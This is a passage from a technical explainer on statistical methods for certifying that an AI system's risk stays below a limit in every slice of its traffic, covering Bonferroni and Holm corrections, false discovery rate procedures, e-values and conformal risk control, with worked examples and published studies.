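A direct audit also has the advantage of needing one margin for sampling error instead of two. If 1,000 runs pass with no failures at either step, the direct 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.30%. Bounding the two steps separately, at 97.5% confidence each to keep 95% overall, gives 0.37% per step, or 0.74% in total.

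Adding the risks of three or more steps and subtracting the overlap for every pair can give a figure that is too low. If three steps all fail on the same 5% of runs, the calculation gives 15% − 15% = 0. Li uses a valid alternative that subtracts fewer overlaps. For three steps, the tester can subtract only the overlap of steps 1 and 2 and the overlap of steps 2 and 3, which gives the correct 5% here. A direct audit avoids the problem, but it needs labels for every step on the same runs. If different suppliers tested the steps on different data, adding the bounds may be the only option.

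In some systems, the parts' contributions to risk add up exactly to the overall risk. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a sequence of three models ordered from cheapest to most expensive. Each question starts with the cheapest model and moves to the next if the model's confidence is too low, so the system accepts at most one model's answer. If the system accepts a model's answers to 10 of 100 questions and two are wrong, the model's error rate on accepted answers is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the system's risk. This contribution, 10% × 20%, has the same form as w_j R_j for a slice.

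The developer can therefore give each model a limit on its contribution, with the limits adding up to α. The guarantee holds even if the models are correlated. There is also no failure probability to divide among the models, because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. The main experiment used a total limit of 45%, which was easy to meet on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, because the cheapest model alone was wrong only 25% of the time.

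### Fifty slices and 3,000 tests

Bonferroni's rule is not always the best way to get a guarantee for every slice. Suppose 50 slices each have 2% of the traffic, and a tester runs 60 tests in each slice, 3,000 in total, without a failure. With a budget of 0.1% per slice, the Bonferroni bound for each slice is 1 − 0.001^(1/60), or 10.9%.

The pooled bound on the overall risk is about 0.1%, which limits each slice's risk to 50 times that, or about 5%, less than half of Bonferroni's limit. The pooled bound needs no correction for 50 slices because it relies on a single event, that all 3,000 tests passed. If even one slice had a risk above 5%, the probability of that event would be below 0.95^60, or 4.6%, however safe the other slices were.

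The same idea leads to a method that does not use traffic shares. The tester calculates an uncorrected 95% upper bound for each slice and uses the highest one as the limit for all slices. This works because the bound for the slice with the highest true risk has at most a 5% chance of being too low, and the highest bound is at least as high as that one. So with 95% confidence, the highest bound covers the riskiest slice and therefore every other slice. In this example it is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%.

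Now suppose that 30 of the 3,000 tests fail, which is the average result for a system with a risk of 1% in every slice. The upper bound on the overall risk is still only 1.35%, but multiplying it by 50 gives a useless limit of 68% per slice. The other methods depend on where the failures occurred:

| Test results | Pooled bound × 50 | Highest uncorrected bound | Bonferroni bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
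| No failures | 5.0% | 4.9% | 10.9% for every slice |
| One failure in each of 30 slices | 68% | 7.7% | 10.9% for 20 slices, 14.4% for 30 |
| 30 failures in one slice | 68% | 61% | 10.9% for 49 slices, 70% for one |

The pooled bound is of little use for individual slices because it uses only the total number of failures, which could all come from one slice. The highest uncorrected bound works well when the slices perform similarly, but a single bad slice raises the bound for all of them. Bonferroni's rule lets the tester report the bad slice separately and keep the bounds for the other 49.

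The developer does not need to correct for the number of slices if it will make only one claim, that every slice is within the limit, and will claim nothing if any slice fails its test. The correction is needed to certify some slices when others fail. The tester has to choose between these methods in advance, because picking whichever gives the best result afterwards can raise the chance of a false claim above the allowed rate.

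### How many tests a slice needs to pass

Good systems often fail zero-failure plans, so a developer also needs to know how likely each slice is to pass a plan that allows some failures. Priye and colleagues call this probability the slice's *availability*. Let e be the largest number of failures whose binomial p-value is at most δ/J. A slice with true risk r has availability P(K ≤ e; r), the probability of e or fewer failures.

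Their main example is a system that answers only when it is confident enough, so only the inputs it answers ("served" examples) count as tests. The risk limit is 10%, the family-wise error budget is 5%, and the true error rate is 5% in every slice. For an 80% chance of certifying any given slice, the system needs:

| Slices | Served examples per slice | Served examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
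| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

With 50 slices and 450 examples in each, a slice passes if it has at most 26 failures, an observed rate of 5.8%.

The number of examples required depends much more on the gap between the true error rate and the limit than on the number of slices. It grows roughly with the inverse square of that gap. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, the gap shrinks from five percentage points to one, and the requirement grows about 30-fold, to 13,407 examples for each of the 50 slices, or about 670,000 in total. If a system is close to the limit, improving it may therefore be cheaper for the developer than collecting more test examples.

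If each of the 50 slices has an 80% chance of passing and their results are independent, the chance that all 50 pass is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. To raise that chance to 80%, the developer needs roughly twice as many examples per slice.

Priye and colleagues also measured how dividing real systems into slices affects certified coverage, the share of cases that the system handles under a certificate. They used an error budget of 10%. For a language model that calls software tools, certified coverage at a 20% risk limit was 79% with one overall certificate and 41% with separate certificates for four categories of tool. For a film recommender at a 10% limit, coverage fell from 32% to 4% when the researchers certified 18 genres separately. It fell less for a filter for toxic comments, from 97% to 85% with five categories.

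More slices do not always reduce coverage, because each slice can have its own confidence threshold. At a 20% limit, the recommender's certified coverage rose from 65% to 79% when the researchers divided the cases into two groups. Each experiment used one trained model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

Unequal error budgets can recover some of the lost coverage. In simulations with three to eight slices, Priye and colleagues compared an equal split with the best possible allocation. When the planner knew every slice's true error rate and traffic share, the best allocation increased certified coverage by 3.8 percentage points on average. The gain was largest with many slices, a strict limit and few tests.

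In practice, a developer has to estimate these quantities from separate planning data. With estimates from one planning sample, the average gain was 1.1 points, and coverage improved in 68% of cases. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates raised the average gain to 1.4 points. The improvement is modest, but it requires no additional certification data and preserves the family-wise guarantee.

### Many candidate policies

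Testing many versions of a system on the same data creates a similar problem. If a tester tries hundreds of versions and keeps the best one, luck may explain much of its result. The tester can again use Bonferroni's rule, now dividing δ by the number of versions tested.

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* measures this effect for a filter that suppresses false heart-rhythm alarms. The filter must keep genuine alarms below 5% of those it suppresses, with 95% confidence. Each candidate policy for the filter combines a threshold for the predicted probability that an alarm is genuine with a threshold for signal reliability. Combining 59 values of the first with 15 of the second gives 885 candidates. At an error budget of 5%/885, a policy needs at least 191 suppressed alarms, none of them genuine, to be certified. If only one policy were tested, it would need 59.

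The researchers also tried omitting the correction, using only the 59 probability thresholds. They did 15 runs, with three trained models for each of five divisions of the data. When they chose the highest threshold whose observed risk was within the 5% limit, the risk on new data exceeded the limit in 10 of the 15 runs. Using a Clopper-Pearson bound without correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3 of the 14 runs that produced a policy. With Bonferroni's rule, none of 14 runs exceeded the limit.

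In a stricter version, the researchers chose a policy on one part of the calibration data, correcting for the number of candidates, and then had to certify it on another part. With 885 candidates, they certified a policy in only 1 of 15 runs. They succeeded in 7 runs with 30 candidates, but in only 1 with three. A small set may not include a good policy, while a large one can make the test too strict for any policy to pass.

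The researchers then used the first part of the data to choose the set of candidates, and obtained certificates in 8 runs. The final test needed no correction because it involved one policy and data that had not been used to choose it. This result is less impressive than the comparison with 1 in 15 suggests, because the researchers devised the rule after seeing the large set fail, and it certified only one more run than the best fixed set. On the dataset's official test split, though, the rule certified all three trained models, compared with two for the 885 candidates.

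Holm's method did not help testers choose a policy, because they need only one candidate to pass and the method's first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's. Its later, easier thresholds are useful for slices, since the developer wants as many slices as possible to pass.

Testing the candidates in a fixed order can avoid the correction. The tester gives each candidate the full error budget δ, stops at the first failure and uses the last candidate that passed. A false certificate is possible only if the first unsafe candidate in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ. Priye and colleagues use this method for the confidence thresholds within each slice, so they divide δ only by the number of slices. The method failed for the alarm filter when the researchers started from the lowest threshold. In 15 of 18 runs, that threshold suppressed no alarms, so there was no evidence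 to certify it and the procedure stopped at the first test.

A developer can discard 884 policies and deploy the one that remains, but cannot discard slices this way, because the users in those slices still need a safe system. Each slice that needs its own certificate also needs enough of its own test data. In the alarm study, the certificate covered all suppressed alarms together, so it gave no separate guarantee for patients without a usable pulse signal. Their risk was 2.6 times that of patients with all signals present, and it exceeded 5% for two of the three trained models.

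These patients account for 6% of the alarms. The part of the data reserved for certification had about 790 alarms, so about 47 would come from this group. Even if the filter suppressed all 47 and none were genuine, that would be fewer than the 59 needed to certify a single policy at 5% without any correction. The researchers conclude that separate certification is not worthwhile for groups this small. The hospital could instead stop the filter from suppressing any alarm without a pulse signal, though some false alarms would then remain.

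## Accepting that some certified slices are wrong

A method that guards against even one false certificate becomes strict when there are many slices, and it can leave most of the safe ones uncertified. Some developers would rather have more certificates and accept that a few are false. Biologists faced a similar choice when they began to test thousands of genes at once, and many adopted the false discovery rate, a measure that Benjamini and Hochberg had introduced in 1995.

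Suppose a tester issues M certificates and V of them are false. The *false discovery proportion* is V/M, or zero if there are no certificates. The tester cannot observe V, so they cannot know this proportion for a particular set of certificates. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the proportion's expected value, its average over all the test data the tester might have drawn. A procedure controls the FDR at level q if it keeps this average at or below q.

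### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The tester chooses q in advance and then takes four steps:

1. Compute a binomial p-value for each of the J slices, assuming that its risk is exactly α.
2. Sort the slices by p-value, smallest first.
3. Give the slice at rank i the threshold q × i/J.
4. Find the last rank at which the p-value is within its threshold, and certify that slice and all those before it.

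The table applies this to ten slices with 150 tests each, using a risk limit of 5% and q = 5%. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.5% for every slice.

| Rank | Failures in 150 tests | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05% | 0.5% | certified | certified |
| 2 | 1 | 0.41% | 1.0% | certified | certified |
| 3 | 2 | 1.82% | 1.5% | – | certified |
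| 4 | 2 | 1.82% | 2.0% | – | certified |
| 5 | 2 | 1.82% | 2.5% | – | certified |
| 6 | 2 | 1.82% | 3.0% | – | certified |
| 7 | 3 | 5.48% | 3.5% | – | – |
| 8 | 4 | 12.6% | 4.0% | – | – |
| 9 | 6 | 37.3% | 4.5% | – | – |
| 10 | 9 | 78.1% | 5.0% | – | – |

Benjamini-Hochberg certifies six slices, while Bonferroni and Holm's method each certify two. Benjamini-Hochberg certifies the third slice even though it misses its own threshold, because the sixth slice meets its threshold.

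The proof is short if the slices' results are independent. Take one unsafe slice, and let M′ be the number of certificates the procedure would issue if this slice's p-value were zero. M′ depends only on the other slices. The unsafe slice receives a certificate exactly when its p-value is at most qM′/J, which happens with probability at most qM′/J. In that case there are M′ certificates, so this one adds 1/M′ to the false discovery proportion. Its average contribution is therefore at most (qM′/J) × (1/M′), or q/J. With J_0 unsafe slices, the FDR is at most qJ_0/J. If a fifth of the slices are unsafe, setting q to 5% gives an FDR of at most 1%, but the developer does not know that share and can only claim 5%.

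Under this procedure, a slice can gain or lose its certificate because of results on other slices. Suppose each of 50 slices passes all 59 of its tests. Every p-value is 4.85%, and the procedure certifies all 50 slices because the threshold at rank 50 is 5%. (Bonferroni's rule would need 135 tests per slice with no failures.) If one slice has a failure, the other 49 are still certified, because the threshold at rank 49 is 4.9%. If two slices have failures, the threshold at rank 48 is 4.8%, which is below 4.85%, so no slice is certified.

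The developer can also influence the result by adding easy slices. Suppose ten slices have risks just above the limit, and the developer adds 90 slices that are certain to pass. The threshold for the best of the ten is then 5% × 91/100, or 4.55%, and the chance that at least one of them receives a false certificate is up to about 37%. The FDR is still only about 0.5%, because any false certificates are counted alongside 90 true ones. The list of slices therefore needs as much scrutiny as the tests.

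The procedure still requires a minimum slice size, because no p-value above q can pass. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) describes an extreme case with six trials per hypothesis. The smallest possible p-value was 1/7, so Benjamini-Hochberg could not make any discoveries at the usual levels.

### Certificates and flags

What counts as a "false discovery" depends on the null hypothesis, the statement that the tester tries to reject. For a certificate, the null hypothesis is "this slice is unsafe", and a false discovery is an unsafe slice that the tester declares safe. An auditor looking for problems starts from "this slice is safe" instead, so a false discovery is a false alarm, and controlling the FDR limits the share of investigations that find nothing wrong.

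An unflagged slice is not necessarily certified. With 150 tests, a risk limit of 5% and no correction for multiple slices, a certificate requires at most two failures and a flag requires at least 13, so a slice with three to 12 failures receives neither.

Most published work on auditing slices issues flags. The tools that *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) surveys, such as SliceLine, Domino and Spotlight, search for regions where a model makes many errors. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) issue both flags and certificates. They control the FDR for flags but the family-wise error rate for certificates, because they consider a false certificate more harmful.

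*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, Slice Finder. The tool searches combinations of features, such as "country = Germany and gender = male", for slices where the model's average loss is higher than on the rest of the data. The difference must be statistically significant and large enough relative to the spread of the losses. For a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, the largest problematic slice it reported in 30,000 census records was married people, with 14,065 records.

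The number of slices to be tested isn't known in advance, so Slice Finder uses *alpha-investing*. This procedure starts with a budget for false discoveries, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it whenever a test yields a discovery. Slice Finder risks the whole budget on every test, so one unsuccessful test can exhaust it. It therefore tests the most promising slices first.

Alpha-investing controls the *marginal* FDR, the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. This can differ greatly from the FDR. If a procedure makes one false discovery in half its runs and 99 true ones in the other half, its marginal FDR is 0.5/50, or 1%, but its FDR is 50%.

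Chung and colleagues compared Bonferroni, Benjamini-Hochberg and alpha-investing on the census data, at significance levels up to 0.01. Benjamini-Hochberg and alpha-investing detected more of the problematic slices than Bonferroni, and alpha-investing did slightly better overall. The comparison is weak evidence about false alarms, because they describe Bonferroni's false discovery rate as high after apparently ranking it lowest.

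The absence of a flag from Slice Finder is only weak evidence that a slice is safe. The search stops once it has found the number of slices the user requested. It also flags a slice only if the model does worse there than on other data, so a model that fails on half of the inputs in every slice would produce no flags.

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether each group's average on some metric differs from a target by more than a fixed tolerance. The null hypothesis is that the difference is within the tolerance. They compute p-values with a method that does not assume a particular distribution for the data, then apply Benjamini-Hochberg to those p-values. Their proof covers groups that do not overlap and holds in the limit of large samples.

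In simulations with two groups and 2,000 repetitions, the false flagging rate never exceeded 1.7%, well below the intended 5%. The procedure missed problems much more often. When the true differences were 0.125 and 0.375, against a tolerance of 0.05, it flagged only 76% of the groups.

The researchers also audited COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They examined how often defendants with high-risk scores reoffended, with a tolerance of one percentage point. In a comparison with white defendants, the procedure flagged Black men under 25, whose rate was higher. In a comparison with the overall average, it flagged women under 25 and white defendants over 45, whose rates were lower.

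Tang and colleagues also offer a "certificate of fairness". They test whether all the differences are zero and certify the model if the data do not show otherwise, so a small sample makes certification easier. If a tester applied the same logic to a risk limit of 5% with only 20 tests, a slice with a true risk of 15% would be certified 65% of the time. Certificates here instead take "unsafe" as the null hypothesis, so a slice with too little data is not certified.

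### What an FDR of 5% leaves open

The false discovery rate (FDR) counts every false certificate the same, whatever the slice's risk or traffic share. If a developer certifies 40 slices with an FDR of 5%, about two may be unsafe, and one of those could receive 30% of the traffic and have a risk of 50%.

If the sampling is sound, the tests make such an extreme error very unlikely. In the ten-slice example, a slice with a risk of 10% has about a 1 in 47,000 chance of two or fewer failures in 150 tests. False certificates therefore go mostly to slices just above the limit. The developer can document this by publishing Bonferroni upper bounds beside the certificates. For a slice with two failures, that bound is 6.0%. So, with 95% confidence for all ten slices together, the risks of the four slices with extra certificates from Benjamini-Hochberg are at most about one percentage point above the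 limit.

Unequal traffic across slices needs a different remedy. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) describes "penalty weights", which Benjamini and Hochberg proposed for hypotheses of unequal importance. If the weights are traffic shares, the false discovery proportion becomes the share of certified traffic that lies in unsafe slices. The threshold at each rank becomes q times the total traffic share of the slices up to that rank. In the ten-slice example, if the first six slices together have 30% of the traffic, the threshold at rank six falls from 3% to 1.5%, and the four slices with two failures each lose their certificates.

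A limit on the traffic-weighted FDR also limits expected overall risk. If a fraction F of the certified traffic is in unsafe slices, the average risk over that traffic is at most (1 − F)α + F. With both α and q at 5%, the expected value of this average risk is at most 9.75%. A developer can also multiply each traffic share by the harm a failure would cause, so that errors in a medical slice count for more than errors in a film-recommendation slice.

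Even with weighting, the FDR is an average over possible test data, while the developer has only one set. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* points out that the proportion of false discoveries can still vary when its average is controlled. *FDR control with adaptive procedures and FDR monotonicity* (2009) measured this variation in simulations with 1,000 hypotheses and a limit of 5%. For an idealised procedure with an FDR of almost exactly 5%, the proportion exceeded 5% in nearly half of the runs. An FDR of 5% allows up to a 10% chance that half or more of the certificates are false.

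A tester can instead require that the proportion exceed a limit γ with probability at most δ. One way is to run Benjamini-Hochberg with q = γδ. For γ = 10% and δ = 5%, that means q = 0.5%. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* develops stepwise methods for the same purpose. One of them gives the slice at rank i the threshold

(g + 1)δ / (J + g + 1 − i),

where g is γi rounded down to a whole number. With γ = 10%, the first nine thresholds are the same as Holm's, because even one false certificate among nine would exceed 10%. At rank 10 of 50 slices, the threshold is 0.24%, compared with 0.12% for Holm and 1% for Benjamini-Hochberg. The stronger claim therefore costs most of the advantage over Holm's method.

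The FDR is most useful for deciding which slices to test further. Suppose a developer screens 500 slices with Benjamini-Hochberg and selects 40. The developer then draws new test data for those 40 and applies Bonferroni's rule, which requires 131 clean tests per slice, or 5,240 in total. The second round gives a simultaneous guarantee for every slice that passes. Because its data are new, the developer splits the error budget among only 40 slices instead of 500. Safe slices that fail the screening remain uncertified, but the developer can test them again later with fresh data.

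### When slices share test data

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their procedure valid for independent results. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the tester samples each slice separately, but not if the same conversation or patient contributes to several slices. The procedure also remains valid under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a low p-value for an unsafe slice must not make low p-values elsewhere less likely. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) gives the example of one-sided tests on positively correlated normal data.

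For any other form of dependence, the *Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/J, which is 2.9 for ten slices, 4.5 for 50 and 6.8 for 500. In the ten-slice example, the first threshold falls to 0.17% and the second to 0.34%, so only one slice is certified, fewer than under Bonferroni's rule. *Differentially Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2018) notes that this can happen. The procedure is therefore a poor choice for a short list of slices, since Bonferroni's rule also works under any dependence and makes a stronger claim.

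The penalty covers the worst case, and ordinary correlations may push the FDR only slightly above q. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, studies correlated normal test statistics, for which other researchers showed earlier in 2026 that the FDR can exceed q. In one of Wei's examples, with 200 tests, the FDR was 4.94% at q = 5% and 0.505% at q = 0.5%, so it exceeded q only in the second case, by 0.005 percentage points.

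Wei also proves an upper limit on the FDR that does not depend on the number of tests or their correlations, but it is far too loose for practical use at ordinary levels. For one-sided tests at q = 5%, the limit is 63%, and guaranteeing an FDR of 5% would require q of about 0.16%. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure gives the same 5% guarantee for 50 slices with q = 1.1%.

Another approach replaces p-values with *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against it. An e-value is like the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis.

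For a slice with a risk limit of 5%, the tester can multiply the e-value by 0.99/0.95 after every pass and by 0.01/0.05 after every failure. This is a bet that the true risk is 1%. If the risk is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1, and for higher risks it is below 1, so the e-value of an unsafe slice is not expected to grow. With this e-value, unlike with a binomial p-value, the tester can add tests and stop at any time.

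Wang and Ramdas's *e-BH procedure* sorts the slices by e-value, largest first, and finds the last rank i at which the e-value is at least J/(qi). It certifies that slice and all those before it. If it certifies M slices, each has an e-value E of at least J/(qM), so 1/M is at most qE/J. Each false certificate adds 1/M to the false discovery proportion, so the proportion is at most the sum of qE/J over all unsafe slices. Each of those e-values has a mean of at most 1, so the FDR is at most qJ_0/J. This bound relies only on the means of the e-values, so it holds under any dependence between slices.

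In the ten-slice example, the e-values are 486 for no failures, 93 for one failure and 18 for two. The first three thresholds are 200, 100 and 67, so e-BH certifies one slice but not the second, whose e-value of 93 is just below 100. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH is often this conservative, with an FDR far below the target.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how controlling the FDR affects the number of true patterns found in a generative model's behaviour, such as a tendency to write long summaries of famous novels. Methods that relied on a language model's judgment had FDRs of 40% to 95%. The researchers then reserved half of the queries for testing the proposed patterns and applied e-BH with a target of 10%. The FDR fell to about 10%, but the number of true patterns found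 also fell, by 36% on average. Their method, DISCO, recovered some of this loss by correcting only for the number of patterns it had tested. These guarantees concern flags, but e-BH works the same way for certificates if the null hypothesis is "unsafe".

### Upper bounds for selected slices only

Developers may want to publish upper bounds on risk only for the certified slices, but ordinary 95% bounds are then misleading. Suppose 50 slices each have a risk just above 5%. On average, two or three of them will have a 95% upper bound below 5% by chance, and if the developer publishes only those bounds, every published bound will be wrong.

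The *false coverage rate* is the expected fraction of published intervals or bounds that miss the true value, counted as zero if the developer publishes none. Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed controlling it at level q by giving each bound an error probability of qM/J, instead of q, when the developer selects M of J slices. The method is valid for independent slices under common selection rules, including selection by Benjamini-Hochberg.

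In the ten-slice example, the developer selects six slices, so each bound gets an error probability of 5% × 6/10, or 3%. For a slice with two failures in 150 tests, the upper bound rises from 4.1% to 4.6%, compared with 6.0% under Bonferroni's rule. The adjusted bounds always agree with the certificates, because if a slice's p-value is at most qM/J, its upper bound with error probability qM/J is at most α. Like the FDR, the false coverage rate is an average over the published slices, so controlling it does not give 95% confidence in any particular bound.

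## Conformal prediction and risk control, slice by slice

The methods so far certify a system whose settings are already fixed. Developers can also use calibration data to choose a setting, such as how confident a chatbot must be before it answers, so that the risk stays below a limit. Two of the four common methods for this, split conformal prediction and conformal risk control, give a calibration-average guarantee, which limits the risk averaged over possible calibration sets. The other two, risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn-then-Test, give a *high-probability guarantee*, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the setting chosen from the developer's own calibration set has a risk of at most α. The difference between these guarantees matters much more with twenty slices than with one.

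### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes a model output a set of answers instead of a single one. A medical classifier might return "stroke or migraine", for example, and the method counts a failure only if the set omits the right answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*:

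1. Define a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits input x badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to y.
2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of n calibration examples.
3. Set the threshold to the kth smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 10%, k is 90.

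The proof uses only ranks. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The set contains the right answer if that rank is k or lower, which happens with probability k/(n + 1), and this is at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces large, unhelpful sets.

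This probability is taken over two random draws, the calibration set and the new input. After calibration, the first draw is fixed, and the system has a particular *coverage*, the share of future inputs whose prediction set contains the right answer. If the data are independent and the scores have no ties, coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution over calibration draws. This is because replacing each score with the fraction of the population that scores lower turns the scores into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the kth smallest of n such numbers.

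For 99 calibration points and a 90% target, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. It falls below 90% in 46% of draws. More data makes the shortfalls smaller but no less frequent. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 points coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, yet it is still below 90% in about 48% of draws. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) argues that coverage varies so much with small calibration sets that the usual guarantee is of little use for predicting the coverage a particular system will achieve.

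### Conformal risk control

Some failures come in degrees. A model that outlines tumours may miss 5% of a tumour or all of it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split conformal prediction to any loss with a maximum B, provided that the loss on each example can only fall or stay the same as a setting λ becomes more cautious. The developer chooses

λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (n × R̂(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

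where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration examples. In effect, the formula adds one imaginary example with the worst possible loss.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the developer could see the new example too, and let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. The new example's loss is at most B, so λ̂ is at least as cautious as λ′. By exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most α at λ′ and no higher at λ̂.

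For pass-or-fail outcomes, B is 1 and the rule becomes (failures + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 99 examples and a 10% limit, it allows up to nine failures, the same as split conformal prediction.

In one experiment, the researchers limited the fraction of polyp pixels that a model missed in images of the gut to 10%. They calibrated on 1,000 images and repeated this for 1,000 random divisions of the data. The measured risk averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The guarantee held, but if the results were roughly normal, the measured risk exceeded 10% in about 45% of the divisions. (Some of that variation comes from measuring the risk on only 781 images.)

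The condition on the loss rules out the error rate among the questions a system chooses to answer, which developers often care about, because a stricter confidence threshold can raise this rate by removing a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, write the rate as E[AL]/E[A], where A is 1 if the system answers and 0 otherwise, and L is the loss. Standard conformal risk control can limit only the numerator, which stays small if the system answers few questions, even if many of those answers are wrong. Yu and Liu instead bound the average of A(L − α), which is at most zero exactly when the error rate among answers is at most α.

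### Guarantees with an error budget

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, start from an upper bound R̂⁺(λ) for each setting, which has at most a δ chance of being below the true risk. The developer begins with the most cautious setting and relaxes it until the bound reaches the limit:

λ̂ = the smallest λ for which R̂⁺(λ′) < α at every λ′ ≥ λ.

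With Hoeffding's inequality and losses between 0 and 1, the condition is

R̂(λ) < α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The researchers include this version only as an illustration, because tighter bounds exist. For pass-or-fail outcomes, they recommend the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound.

The developer may try thousands of settings without dividing δ among them, because risk falls steadily as λ rises and so only one setting's bound has to hold. That setting is λ*, where the true risk is exactly α. The procedure can end at a riskier setting only if the bound at λ* is below α, which happens with probability at most δ.

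*Learn-then-Test* drops the requirement that risk fall steadily. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat each of N candidate settings as a hypothesis, "the risk at λ_j is above α", and compute its p-value p_j. They then apply any method that controls the family-wise error rate. With Bonferroni's rule, the acceptable settings are

all λ_j for which p_j ≤ δ/N.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting on this list has a risk of at most α, so the developer can pick whichever is most useful, even using the same data to choose. The same reasoning applies to the alarm filter with 885 candidate policies. If the developer tests the settings in an order fixed beforehand and stops at the first failure, they again don't need to divide δ by N.

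Split conformal prediction can also give a high-probability guarantee if the developer uses a stricter threshold. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proves that the kth smallest score is a strict enough threshold if a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α is at most n − k with probability at most δ. With 99 examples, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the developer must use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. This condition is the binomial test for a fixed system, with the n − k calibration examples above the threshold counted as failures.

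### Twenty slices with 99 points each

Suppose a developer has 20 slices, draws 99 independent calibration examples from each, and uses split conformal prediction with a 10% target risk in each slice. On average, about nine slices will have a risk above 10%. The chance that none does is about 0.54^20, which is less than 1 in 200,000. In half of all cases, the worst slice has a risk of 16% or more. The guarantee for each slice is still correct, because it covers only the slice's average risk over calibration draws, which is at most 10%.

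The union bound can't combine these 20 guarantees into one, because it adds up the probabilities that certificates are false, and a calibration-average guarantee doesn't directly limit those probabilities. The developer can limit them with Markov's inequality, since a risk that averages at most m exceeds α with probability at most m/α. But with 20 slices, that probability can be at most 0.25% per slice, so the developer would have to aim for an average risk of 0.025%, which takes at least 3,999 calibration examples in each slice.

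The methods with an error budget need far fewer. The table gives the largest number of failures allowed in 99 examples at a 10% limit, with δ = 5% for the high-probability methods:

| Method | One slice | 20 slices at once |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction or conformal risk control | 9 | no joint guarantee |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets, exact binomial bound | 4 | 2 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets, Hoeffding bound | impossible | impossible |
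| Learn-then-Test, fixed order | 4 | 2 |
| Learn-then-Test, Bonferroni over 100 settings | 1 | impossible |

"Impossible" means that even zero failures would not be enough. The joint guarantee for 20 slices moves the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 97th. This makes the sets larger, and they contain the right answer 97% of the time on average.

Guarantees that hold on average over calibration draws combine into a pooled guarantee. If each slice's risk has a mean of at most α over those draws, then the traffic-weighted average of the slices' risks also has a mean of at most α. These guarantees are enough for a developer who only wants to limit the average overall risk.

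### Calibrating inside each slice

Calibrating each slice on its own data is called *Mondrian* calibration, after the painter's grids of rectangles. It stops a good average from hiding a bad slice and allows a different limit for each slice. A spam filter does more harm by discarding a real email than by letting spam through, so its developer can set a stricter limit for real emails. Within a slice, the calibration examples and new inputs are still exchangeable, so the earlier proofs apply unchanged.

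Slices cannot shrink indefinitely. Vovk proves that if a method predicts numbers and guarantees 1 − α coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution, its intervals are infinitely wide with probability at least 1 − α. (The exception is an input with a positive probability of recurring exactly, which is a slice in its own right.)

Mondrian calibration also requires the system to know which slice a new input belongs to. Fischer, Willms and colleagues (2024), in *Subgroup-Specific Risk-Controlled Dose Estimation in Radiotherapy*, studied a case where the system does not know this. Their model predicts an interval for the radiation dose at each point of a patient's body. The most important slice is the path of the beam, but they defined it by the true dose, which is unknown when the model runs. With one pooled threshold and a 10% limit on misses, the intervals missed the true dose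 at 93% to 100% of points in the beam, depending on the tumour site.

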